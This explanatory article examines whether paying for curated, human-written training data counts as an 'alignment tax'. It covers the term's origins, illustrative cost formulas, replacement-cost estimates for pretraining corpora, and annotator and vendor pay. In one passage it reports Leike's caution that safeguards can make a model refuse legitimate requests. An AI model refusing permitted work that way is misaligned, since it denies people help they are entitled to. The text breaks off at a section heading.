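# The cost of curated, human-written training data as an alignment tax

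## What is an alignment tax, and which data costs belong in it?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, compared with building an equally capable system without that work. Part of that cost can come from training text. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, copy most of their human-written text from the web at almost no charge. They also pay people to write answers, judge answers and select training text, and they pay some publishers for the use of their archives. Whether a payment belongs in the tax depends on how the text affects the model, which depends partly on when in training it is used.

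### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely, repeating this across trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but later they are usually "right" or "around".

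Much of this text is scraped data, which automated crawlers copy from web pages, usually without payment to the writers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5. Both companies run crawlers and use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic also reports using licensed data, meaning text and images obtained under paid agreements with the rights holders. Both companies add synthetic data, which other models generate.

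Developers then discard much of the text, including duplicates, spam and hate speech, and they may favour pages that look educational or technical. Curated data is text that someone has selected, filtered or commissioned for its quality or content. This category overlaps with the others, since a scraped page that passes a strict filter is also curated.

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Post-training, the set of later stages, turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the aim as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a published "constitution". The leading companies keep most of the recipe private, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, sets it out stage by stage. After pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through "midtraining", on a smaller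 mix of text chosen for its quality, and then a separate stage that extends the model to longer documents. Three kinds of post-training follow:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are example answers that a person, or nowadays often another model, has written.
- In preference tuning, it learns from preference comparisons, judgments of which of two or more answers is better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers as the human judges would, and then trains the main model to earn high scores. Olmo 3 uses a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which needs no scoring model.
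- In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a problem and a grader marks the result. An RL environment packages the task with its grader: a piece of faulty software, say, with tests that pass once the fault is gone. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call such environments central to how the leading laboratories now train.

Post-training datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that used the Olmo 3 recipe, trained on 2.1 million examples for imitation and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. But most of this material can't be collected by crawling the web. Someone has to make it, which may take paid human work or computing time. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic training data.

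A developer who goes beyond free text pays separately for human feedback and examples, for selecting the pretraining text, and for licences. The case for calling each one an alignment cost differs a good deal.

### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in August 2019 at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is merely competent. The tax is the gap between the two, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had already described it in terms of time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax lists Yudkowsky's February 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant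 development time* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's).

When Christiano posted the talk online as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah summarised the tax in a comment as the "extra technical cost for safety", and noted that in Christiano's scheme it applies to alignment and not to competence. Money spent on data that only makes a model better at chemistry is therefore not part of the tax.

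LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax counts extra developer time, extra computing and lower performance as costs, as well as money. If there is no tax, an aligned system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, alignment destroys all the system's usefulness, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Christiano sees two ways to handle the cases in between: companies and governments can agree to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

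Machine-learning papers have since narrowed the term. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the loss part of the definition, which states that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. It describes one study that found RLHF damaged translation and reading comprehension, and another that found safer reasoning models lost more of their general ability. These studies are evidence that losses occur, but "inevitably" is too strong. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2021, in a passage that Wiktionary quotes, that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes", and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness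 together rather than assuming a loss.

A more basic problem with this narrow usage is that it excludes spending on data, such as annotators' wages. A company could spend heavily on human feedback and still have an alignment tax of zero if its model lost no points on any test.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, included money and time in the definition again. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (the effort and expense of aligning it) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one).

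Leike prefers to measure a performance tax by the extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it is used, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but it works out to 30%, because ten tasks would take 13 attempts instead of 10.

Leike lists pay for human feedback as a development tax, along with researchers' time and computing. His example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and comparisons. His "pretty rough" guess is that this cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. That includes engineers and code as well as annotators, so the data alone cost less. Leike adds that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar work, because most of the cost did not depend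 on the model's size. A fixed cost becomes a smaller percentage of the total as models get more expensive, although Leike also expects developers to choose to spend more on aligning more expensive models.

Human data takes time as well as money. Leike lists seven sequential steps in the alignment pipeline of that period. Three of them are collecting prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, and a fourth is human evaluation of the result. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 but was down to three months when Leike wrote, because the team could reuse much of its data and code.

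Leike does not discuss the other data costs, so they still need to be classified. Filtering the pretraining text is a development cost, and it can also cause a performance tax if the filter removes something the model needed. RL environments are a development cost of alignment only to the extent that their graders score behaviour. An environment that rewards only working software is a capability expense. Licence fees are not part of the alignment tax.

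In a competitive market, Leike is most worried about performance taxes. Customers who care about a capability will move to a rival whose model is better at it because switching is easy, and even a 10% tax "might be prohibitive". He points to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he concedes that the products differed in other ways. High development taxes discourage companies from investing in alignment at all. If alignment work delays a release, the company loses income from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model in the meantime.

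On this account, spending on data looks like one of the milder taxes. A company pays for a set of comparisons once and spreads the cost over everything it sells afterwards, whereas a performance tax recurs with every query. Sometimes a company can trade one for the other. OpenAI, for example, recovered most of InstructGPT's lost test scores by mixing pretraining text into the later training. But a company needs the money for data at the start, before it has any sales to spread the cost over.

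### The tax as a percentage

Let A be the cost of the aligned system and B the cost of an equally capable unaligned one. Then

T = (A − B) / B

where T is the tax. Take a developer with invented round numbers. An unaligned model costs $100 million. To align it, the developer spends $4 million on data with no other use, such as judgments of which refusals were appropriate. A is $104 million, B is $100 million, and the tax is 4%. The same $4 million would be a tax of 0.4% on a billion-dollar model and 40% on a ten-million-dollar one.

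The definition requires the two models to be equally capable. If the aligned model is worse at some tasks, A must therefore include the cost of making up the difference. If it is better, B must include the cost of bringing the unaligned model up to the same standard.

### When the same data does two jobs

Suppose a physician writes a correct answer to a question about combining two drugs, admits that the evidence on one point is thin, and tells the patient when to call a doctor. A developer who buys the answer as a demonstration gets both medical knowledge and honest behaviour for a single fee. How much of it is alignment tax?

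Developers' own descriptions don't help divide data costs between safety and other purposes. OpenAI writes that data from partners and human trainers improves "the quality, safety, and performance of our models", without separating the three. OpenAI also reports working with experienced professionals on data that represents real office work, so that its models can better assist with it. Anthropic hires crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). The last two are plainly safety work. Preference selection could serve any of several purposes, because people who choose the better of two answers reward accuracy, good manners and caution together.

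If the developer in the invented example also spends $20 million on such dual-purpose expert data, its total is $124 million: $100 million on the basic model, $4 million on safety-only data and $20 million on the experts. A is the same however the expert data is classified, but B depends on how much of it counts as capability, because the unaligned developer would have paid for that share too.

| Share of the expert data counted as alignment | A ($ million) | B ($ million) | Tax |
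|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 124 | 100 | 24% |
| Half | 124 | 110 | 12.7% |
| None | 124 | 120 | 3.3% |

The same invoices give a tax of 3% or 24%, depending on how the data cost is allocated. Splitting the cost in half is arbitrary. In principle, the formula requires no split, because B is the lowest cost of reaching the same capability without regard for alignment. If $8 million of extra computing would have improved capability as much as the experts did, B is $108 million and the tax is 14.8%. But nobody builds the unaligned version, so its actual cost is never observed.

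The size of the tax also depends on the choice of twin. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares the aligned model with the raw pretrained one, so all of post-training could count towards the tax. But a raw pretrained model is a poor assistant and hardly "equally capable". Anthropic mentions a more realistic comparison, a "helpful-only" version of its model without safeguards. A developer who wanted only that version would presumably still buy most of the expert data, which puts the answer closer to the bottom row of the table.

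The two extreme rows are the useful ones because counting joint costs in full gives an upper bound on the tax, and leaving them out gives a lower bound. If even the upper bound is small beside the rest of a developer's budget, it matters little how joint costs are attributed.

### When the tax is negative

Buyers may see alignment as a benefit rather than a burden. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. He also reports that in human evaluations, people on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to copy. He says raw models are hard to use because "they aren't trying to help you". He cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safeguards, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

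When work on alignment brings in more than it costs, some writers call it an alignment windfall. The formula can include a windfall if whatever extra the aligned model earns is subtracted from A. If buyers pay $30 million more for the aligned model in the invented example, its net cost drops from $124 million to $94 million, and the tax becomes −6% with the expert data counted in full, −14.5% with half of it, and −21.7% with none. T then measures the effect on the developer's overall position instead of a tax on cost, so it should not be mixed with figures that count only cost.

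If expert data pays for itself, a developer with no interest in safety would buy it too, so its cost belongs in B, not in the tax. The tax then covers only the data that customers will not reward, which is the $4 million in the example. That data may matter most for safety. Customers notice a rude or useless answer right away, but they can hardly notice that a model would have refused to help a stranger build a weapon.

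### Do licence fees count?

Suppose one developer scrapes a newspaper archive and another pays the publisher to license the same text. If everything else in training is the same, they get the same model, regardless of payment or consent. The narrow definition of the alignment tax counts only spending that changes how the model behaves, so it excludes the licence fee.

Real licences are harder to classify. When asked on a disclosure form whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no. It explained that its partnerships may give it access to non-public archives and metadata, as well as the right to display partners' content to users, and that it does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data. Display rights are a product expense. Private archives can change the model through what their text contains, since a crawler could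 not have fetched them. An archive's price would count towards the alignment tax, as a curated data cost, if a developer bought it to make the model more honest, but it is a capability cost if the archive only adds knowledge.

Respecting consent can also affect a model by reducing its training data. Both companies say they respect robots.txt, the file a website's owner uses to list what crawlers should not access. A developer who honours every refusal has less text to train on, which may lower the model's performance even though the developer pays nothing to honour them.

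A broader definition would include licence fees. On this view, responsible development includes how a company gets its materials, and a model built from text taken against its authors' wishes is not fully aligned with human values, even if it behaves well. Anthropic takes a similar position on labour when it promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation". Higher pay may improve the annotators' judgments, but the company presents it as an obligation to the workers. There is also an economic argument for counting the fees, because a developer who pays for licences while a rival scrapes is at the same kind of disadvantage as one who pays for safety work while a rival does none.

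Adding $11 million of licence fees to the middle row of the table leaves the narrow tax at 12.7% but raises the broad tax to 22.7%, because A rises to $135 million while B stays at $110 million. The narrow figure better measures what aligned behaviour costs. A model can be honest or deceptive whether or not its training data was licensed, so a total that includes the fees would count spending that bought no alignment. The fees are still a real cost of responsible development and belong on a separate line.

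The broad figure, unlike the cost of feedback, also depends on the law. If courts or legislatures made every developer buy licences, the unaligned rival would have to pay too. The $11 million would then be part of both A and B, and the tax would fall to 11.6% even on the broad definition.

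## What would it cost to pay people to write a training corpus?

The baseline for any paid alternative to scraped text is the cost of running crawlers and filters. The two costs can be compared in dollars per billion tokens. A billion tokens is about 750 million English words, and a large model now trains on more than 10 trillion tokens.

### What scraped text costs

Chan (2025), in *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025*, used twelve machines in Amazon's cloud to fetch 1.005 billion pages for about $462. Only a small part of what a crawler fetches is usable text, since pages are full of menus, code, advertisements and duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough estimate of the yield. It describes FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion English tokens extracted from 96 of Common Crawl's periodic crawls, or about 156 billion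 tokens per crawl. Each crawl covers one to four billion pages, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* (2025). If a crawl covers two billion pages, each page yields about 78 usable tokens, and Chan's crawl cost about $6 per billion usable tokens. The full range of crawl sizes gives $3 to $12.

That price is for a hobbyist's stripped-down crawl. Chan's crawler ignored anything that needed JavaScript, kept to about a million popular domains and truncated long pages to fit on the machines' own disks. At the storage rate Chan quotes, keeping 250 terabytes of raw pages in Amazon's standard service would cost $5,500 a month, twelve times the cost of fetching them. The extracted text is far smaller, and storing a billion tokens of it costs about seven cents a month.

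Common Crawl's accounts give a more realistic figure because they include salaries and years of upkeep. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* uses its tax filings to put donations from 2007 through 2022 at a little under $4.2 million, nearly all from its founder, Gil Elbaz. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* lists expenses of $600,149 for 2023 and $1,326,638 for 2024. The total is about $6.1 million, or roughly $400 per billion tokens in FineWeb. This overstates the cost of the text because FineWeb discards every language except English, but also understates it because Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme. Developers can download the archive for free.

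Filtering adds little to the cost. To pick out educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had a language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, used most of those scores to train a small classifier, and ran the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Running it took 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At $2 an hour, that cost $12,000, or 80 cents per billion tokens scored and $9 per billion of the 1.3 trillion that passed. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) also assumes $2, close to the year's median on-demand price for the chip it used. Deciding which filters to use cost more than running the classifier. The team trained over 70 small models on differently processed text, which took about 80,000 hours and cost $160,000, or $11 per billion tokens of FineWeb.

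Even if we charged all of these costs, including those of Common Crawl's whole history, to the 1.3 trillion educational tokens and discarded the rest, the text would cost only about $4,800 per billion tokens, or less than a cent per thousand words.

None of these figures includes the cost of writing the pages, some of which were written for paying readers. PPC Land, summarising an investigation in The Atlantic, reports that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of articles from behind newspaper paywalls. The crawler can collect them because it never runs the code that checks whether a reader has a subscription.

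### Kandpal and Raffel's estimate

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. This is a replacement cost, like the figure an insurer uses for a house that has burned down.

The calculation needs a writing speed and a wage. Kandpal and Raffel assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. The price of a word is the hourly wage divided by the words written in an hour:

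$3.85 / 1,800 = $0.00214

At $2.14 per thousand words and three quarters of a word per token, the replacement cost of a billion-token corpus would be $1.6 million. That is about 4,000 times Common Crawl's $400 and more than 300 times the deliberately inflated $4,800.

The estimate of training cost uses the method of *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which spreads the purchase price of a computing cluster over its working life, charges each model for the chip-hours it uses, and adds electricity. That study counts research staff separately. Among the models it breaks down, hardware makes up 47 to 64% of the full development cost and energy 2 to 6%, which leaves between a third and a half for staff. The data therefore looks more expensive when compared with the training run alone than with the whole project.

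In the summary figure, the datasets cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training runs. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4. For DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, it is about 6,000, well above that range.

The gap between those two models comes more from the cost of computing than from the cost of text. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-4's text at 4.9 trillion words, a figure labeled speculative since it rests on secondhand reports of 13 trillion tokens in two passes over the same text. At $2.14 per thousand, those words would cost $10.5 billion, and a ratio of 300 implies that the training run cost about $35 million. DeepSeek-V3's text would cost two or three times as much as GPT-4's, but DeepSeek spent about a sixth as much on the run. So the ratio can rise because engineers have made training cheaper, even if writing hasn't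 become more valuable.

### Reworking the DeepSeek-V3 figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures of 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 2.788 million GPU hours for the full training. At the report's price of $2 per GPU hour, the training cost $5.576 million. The cost of paying people to write 14.8 trillion tokens depends on how many words are in a token.

If every token counts as one word, the corpus costs $31.7 billion, or 5,700 times the cost of the training run. This conversion comes closest to the published 6,000. At three quarters of a word per token, the corpus has 11.1 trillion words and costs $23.7 billion, or 4,300 times as much as the run. DeepSeek's help page on counting tokens, *Token 用量计算*, says that an English word is usually one token, but also that an English character is about 0.3 of a token. A typical word with its following space is about six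 characters, so by the second rule a word is about 1.8 tokens. The corpus then has 8.2 trillion words and costs $17.6 billion, or 3,200 times as much as the run.

The choice of unit thus changes the answer by a factor of 1.8. It is also easy to get wrong, because the standard database, *Compute-intensive models*, lists GPT-4's text in words but that of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model, in tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch's figures, gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. "Word" also has no settled meaning for Chinese text or computer code.

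The $5.576 million figure is just as open to question, because DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and test runs. Using the three-quarters conversion, the text would still have cost 43 times more than the whole programme even if the programme had cost a hundred times that figure.

The same conversion allows all the costs to be set side by side:

| Item | Cost per billion tokens |
|---|---|
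| Scoring text with FineWeb's classifier | $0.80 |
| Fetching pages, at Chan's cost | $6 |
| FineWeb's test runs | $11 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | $377 |
| Common Crawl's funding and spending to 2024, spread over FineWeb | $400 |
| Writing, at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $1,600,000 |

Corpora have grown since the last of the 64 models. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, released in February 2026, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3, released in 2025. At the same rate, paying people to write these corpora would cost about $46 billion and $58 billion, respectively. But people did not write every token in recent corpora. Other models generated more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large.

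### How low is the estimate?

Kandpal and Raffel call their wage assumption highly conservative, and the assumed writing speed of thirty words a minute also keeps the estimate low. That is a comfortable typing speed for someone who already knows what to say, and it leaves no time for research, revision or fact-checking. Even at that speed, writing DeepSeek-V3's 11.1 trillion training words would take 6.2 billion hours, or about a year of full-time work for three million people.

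The cost is proportional to the wage and inversely proportional to writing speed. The table shows the cost for DeepSeek-V3 under a few other assumptions about both. The $15 wage and the slower and faster speeds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Per thousand words | Whole corpus | Multiple of training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.85 an hour, dictated at 150 words a minute | $0.43 | $4.7 billion | 850 |
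| $3.85 an hour, 30 words a minute | $2.14 | $23.7 billion | 4,300 |
| $3.85 an hour, 10 words a minute | $6.42 | $71 billion | 12,800 |
| $15 an hour, 30 words a minute | $8.33 | $93 billion | 16,600 |
| $15 an hour, 10 words a minute | $25 | $278 billion | 49,800 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica's actual cost | $856 | $9.5 trillion | 1.7 million |

The last row uses Kandpal and Raffel's own check of their method against the recorded cost of producing the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which was about 400 times their estimate. Most web pages had neither the expert contributors nor the editors that an encyclopaedia needs, so 86 cents a word would be too high for a forum thread. But the check shows how much the method can underestimate the cost of the careful reference prose that developers most want to keep.

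The writing would cost as little as DeepSeek's training run only if writers were paid $0.0005 per thousand words, or five cents for a 100,000-word book. No plausible wage or writing speed would bring the price that low, so the finding that the text would cost more than the computing holds for this model. The finding is less certain for the models at the bottom of Kandpal and Raffel's range, where the text would cost only about 10 times as much as the computing. For those models, counting staff and failed experiments as part of training could remove much of the gap.

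### Replacement cost is not a market price

Kandpal and Raffel argue that paying the people who produced the training data should be the largest expense in making a model, but the arithmetic alone does not establish that. A replacement cost is the cost of making something again, whereas a market price depends on what a buyer would pay and a seller would accept. The owner of an old newspaper archive has already paid the reporters. Selling a copy costs the owner only the business that the sale takes away, which might be a lot if a chatbot then answers questions that used to bring in readers, or nothing if nobody was reading the archive. The buyer won't pay more than the text adds to the model's earnings. The amounts publishers receive under licences and court settlements need not be anywhere near $2.14 per thousand words.

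Replacement cost limits what a buyer will pay for existing text only if the buyer could commission an equally good substitute. Britannica's owners would not have accepted 1/400 of their costs as payment for its text just because a minimum-wage typist could produce the same number of words for that amount.

Economists call text non-rival because copying it leaves the original intact. The 64 estimates shouldn't be added together, since many of the models were trained on the same web pages, and a corpus commissioned once could serve them all. If ten developers had shared the cost of DeepSeek-V3's text, each would have paid $2.4 billion, still about 430 times the cost of the training run. Non-rivalry is a good argument against charging every user the full cost of writing, but a weaker one for paying writers nothing. Somebody has to bear the cost of the first copy, and writers who expect no income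 may write less or put their work where crawlers can't reach it.

A third objection is that much of the web repeats itself. PPC Land quotes Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, on The Atlantic's journalism: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." Much of the text is also repeated literally. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, 36 trillion tokens shrank to 4 trillion. This hardly improved their test models, so they chose to compare pages only within each crawl. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens can therefore include the same page many times, but an employer would pay for it to be written only once. Writing 4 trillion tokens would cost $6.4 billion, compared with $24 billion for 15 trillion.

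Some text may be unnecessary even if it isn't duplicated. A small model trained on FineWeb's educational pages reached about 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on another dataset, Matrix, needed 300 billion. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites reported efficiency gains of six to nine times from curation, filtering and synthetic text.

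This objection affects the total cost of the writing much more than the ratio of that cost to the cost of computing. If DeepSeek had needed only a ninth of its text, the writing would have cost $2.6 billion instead of $23.7 billion. But training a model of the same size on a ninth of the tokens also takes roughly a ninth of the computing, so the text would still have cost about 4,300 times as much as the training run. The ratio falls only when a model is trained on the same text more than once, as GPT-4 reportedly was, because each extra pass uses more computing but no more writing.

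The most damaging objection to the $23.7 billion estimate is that nobody would buy that much text at that price. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens because they were nearly free. At $1.6 million per billion tokens, it would have bought a small fraction of that, chosen it carefully, trained on it repeatedly and filled the gaps with model-written text. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what developers have saved or what they would owe in a fair market. Kandpal and Raffel call it "a significant financial liability" and compare data costs with the revenues of ten firms, but a liability also requires a legal or moral claim.

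### What the estimate is good for

The estimate is still a useful measure of how much unpaid labour goes into a model. It also shows how much the economics of pretraining depend on copying text for free. DeepSeek spent only $0.0005 on computing for each thousand words, so paying even one cent per thousand for the text would have cost 20 times as much as the training run.

This cost matters less for the alignment tax, because commissioned text, like licences, would add nothing to the tax if every developer had to buy it. The tax would fall from 4% to below 0.02% if the hypothetical developer that spends $4 million aligning a $100 million model and its careless rival each also had to buy a $23.7 billion corpus. If only the careful developer bought one, the broad version of the tax would be about 24,000%, and no developer would choose to be careful.

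The figures also rule out making models safer by replacing the web with text that people write specially to set a good example. Commissioned writing has to be confined to much smaller datasets, where the cost is manageable. The post-training recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* used 2.1 million examples for the model to imitate. If people had written all of them, at an assumed 200 words each, the 420 million words would have cost $0.9 million at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and about $360 million at Britannica's.

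## What do annotators and data vendors charge?

Developers buy much of their commissioned text from data vendors, which recruit people to write and judge text and then sell the results. By the estimates below, prices range from a few dollars for a quick judgment to well over a thousand dollars for a specialist's day of work, and the workers receive only part of that.

### What vendors sell

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) is an investigation of the data trade published on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu (虎嗅). In it, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of the American vendor Mercor, recalls when the work meant sorting spam and marking stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars, which any diligent person could do. Preference comparisons came next. Mercor later began recruiting people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write worked solutions and marking criteria.

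Vendors now mainly sell hours of a person's time, comparisons, demonstrations, rubrics and RL environments. A rubric is a list of conditions that a good answer must meet, which a grader can mark separately. According to 虎嗅, some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions, and a few need more than 100. ExpertEval, a test from the Chinese vendor UniPat, has 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law with about 22 conditions each, so its experts had to decide on about 70,000 conditions.

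To price an order, a vendor starts from what an expert normally earns for similar work and how many hours the job takes. It then adds the cost of organising the work, writing the grader, building any software and finding errors. The developer pays an agreed price per task or per project, and the vendor pays its workers.

The table applies this method to hourly rates reported in 2025 and 2026. The working times are invented. The last column adds a vendor mark-up of 50% to the worker's pay, which is roughly what Mercor charges.

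| Product | Worker and hourly pay | Assumed time | Worker receives | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Generalist, $30 | 5 minutes | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| Everyday demonstration | Generalist, $30 | 30 minutes | $15 | $22.50 |
| Rubric for one question | Physicist, $170 | 3 hours | $510 | $765 |
| Legal demonstration | Lawyer, $400 | 2 hours | $800 | $1,200 |
| Task for an existing RL environment | Software engineer, $120 | 8 hours | $960 | $1,440 |

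At these prices, having people judge all 150,000 pairs of answers in the *Alignment Pretraining* recipe would cost about $560,000. The 2.1 million demonstrations would cost $47 million if generalists wrote them and $2.5 billion if lawyers did. A developer can therefore buy human comparisons in bulk but has to limit how many expert demonstrations it buys.

The price also depends on who else may use the data. Mahapatra says that Mercor designs some datasets with one laboratory for its exclusive use and sells others to several customers, who share the cost of the experts and reviewers. Selling similar data to the same customer twice is harder, because a developer that buys 100,000 items may reword them into 300,000. A vendor that has delivered data on one branch of law therefore has to move on to another.

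### From crowd workers to experts

Annotators who worked on the first ChatGPT were at the low end of the pay scale. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that Kenyan annotators took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. It hired them through an outsourcing company, Sama, which charged $12.50 an hour, six to nine times their take-home pay. Sama replied that the workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that its fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers.

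By 2024 developers wanted judgments that most crowd workers couldn't give. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2024) that "you now need a lawyer to label stuff", which he called a crazy use of legal hours. The article also lists doctors, scientists and people with doctorates among the expensive new labellers.

Rates have kept climbing. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, paid around $30 an hour on its platform Data Annotation Tech, according to the December 2025 feature *Feeding the machine*. PULSE's *Lawyers are working nights and weekends to train AI* (2026) puts the rate for lawyers at $200 an hour in July 2026. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which takes its figures from Bloomberg.

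| Date of report | Workers | Pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Kenyan annotators at Sama | $1.32 to $2 an hour | Take-home pay |
| December 2025 | Workers on Surge's platform | About $30 an hour | Reported pay |
| July 2026 | Lawyers | $200 an hour | Headline rate |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | Up to $120 an hour | Advertised |
| October 2026 | Condensed-matter physicists | $170 an hour | Advertised |
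| October 2026 | Attorneys | Up to $400 an hour | Advertised |
| November 2026 | Students in China, through subcontractors | 1.5 to 3 yuan an item (22 to 44 cents) | Piece rate |

Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings because they leave out how many hours of work are available and how long applicants spend qualifying. The two figures for lawyers also don't show that pay doubled in three months, because the $400 is a maximum and may be for a rarer speciality.

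The student pay in the bottom row works out to between $1.30 and $2.70 an hour if each item takes ten minutes, about what the Kenyan annotators took home. Expert work has grown alongside cheap labelling without replacing it. PYMNTS reports that even on Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts make up only 30% of participants.

### How Mercor's revenue divides

Mercor's finances are the best evidence of how much of a developer's payment reaches the workers. The company's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen that July by The Information, an American technology-news site. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the top customers.

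Two Chinese articles relay more of The Information's findings. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives the same contractor share and second-quarter margin. 茄子 wrongly presents the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, but The Information compared six months of 2026 with twelve months of 2025.

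Developers of foundation models paid Mercor about $559 million in six months. Mercor paid contractors about $409 million of its total revenue, which left a gross margin of about $205 million for its own staff, software, other expenses and profit. Contractors' pay and the gross margin add up to almost exactly the total revenue, so contractors must account for nearly all the direct costs.

At a margin of 33%, a developer pays about $1.50 for each dollar that reaches a worker. In 2025 the figure was $1.37. Mercor forecasts margins of 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. Developers would then pay $1.85 and $2.27 if contractors were still the only direct cost. However, the company attributes the forecast to growth and a changing mix of business, so it may be counting more on software sales than on a higher mark-up on labour.

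Revenue figures for data vendors come in several kinds, which are easy to confuse. Mercor's $614 million is gross revenue, meaning everything customers paid. Subtracting payments to contractors would leave net revenue of about $205 million. Annualized revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's was $2 billion in June 2026, based on $167 million for that month, although the company had averaged only $102 million a month since January. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October, but customers have not yet paid the company that much in a year.

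Mercor wants to depend less on AI laboratories, and expects to earn more from start-ups and large corporations than from foundation-model makers by 2028. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which its chief executive announces $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation, is largely a pitch to large corporations. Mercor's revenue is a good measure of what AI developers spend for now, but it will become a worse one if the plan works.

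### The other American vendors

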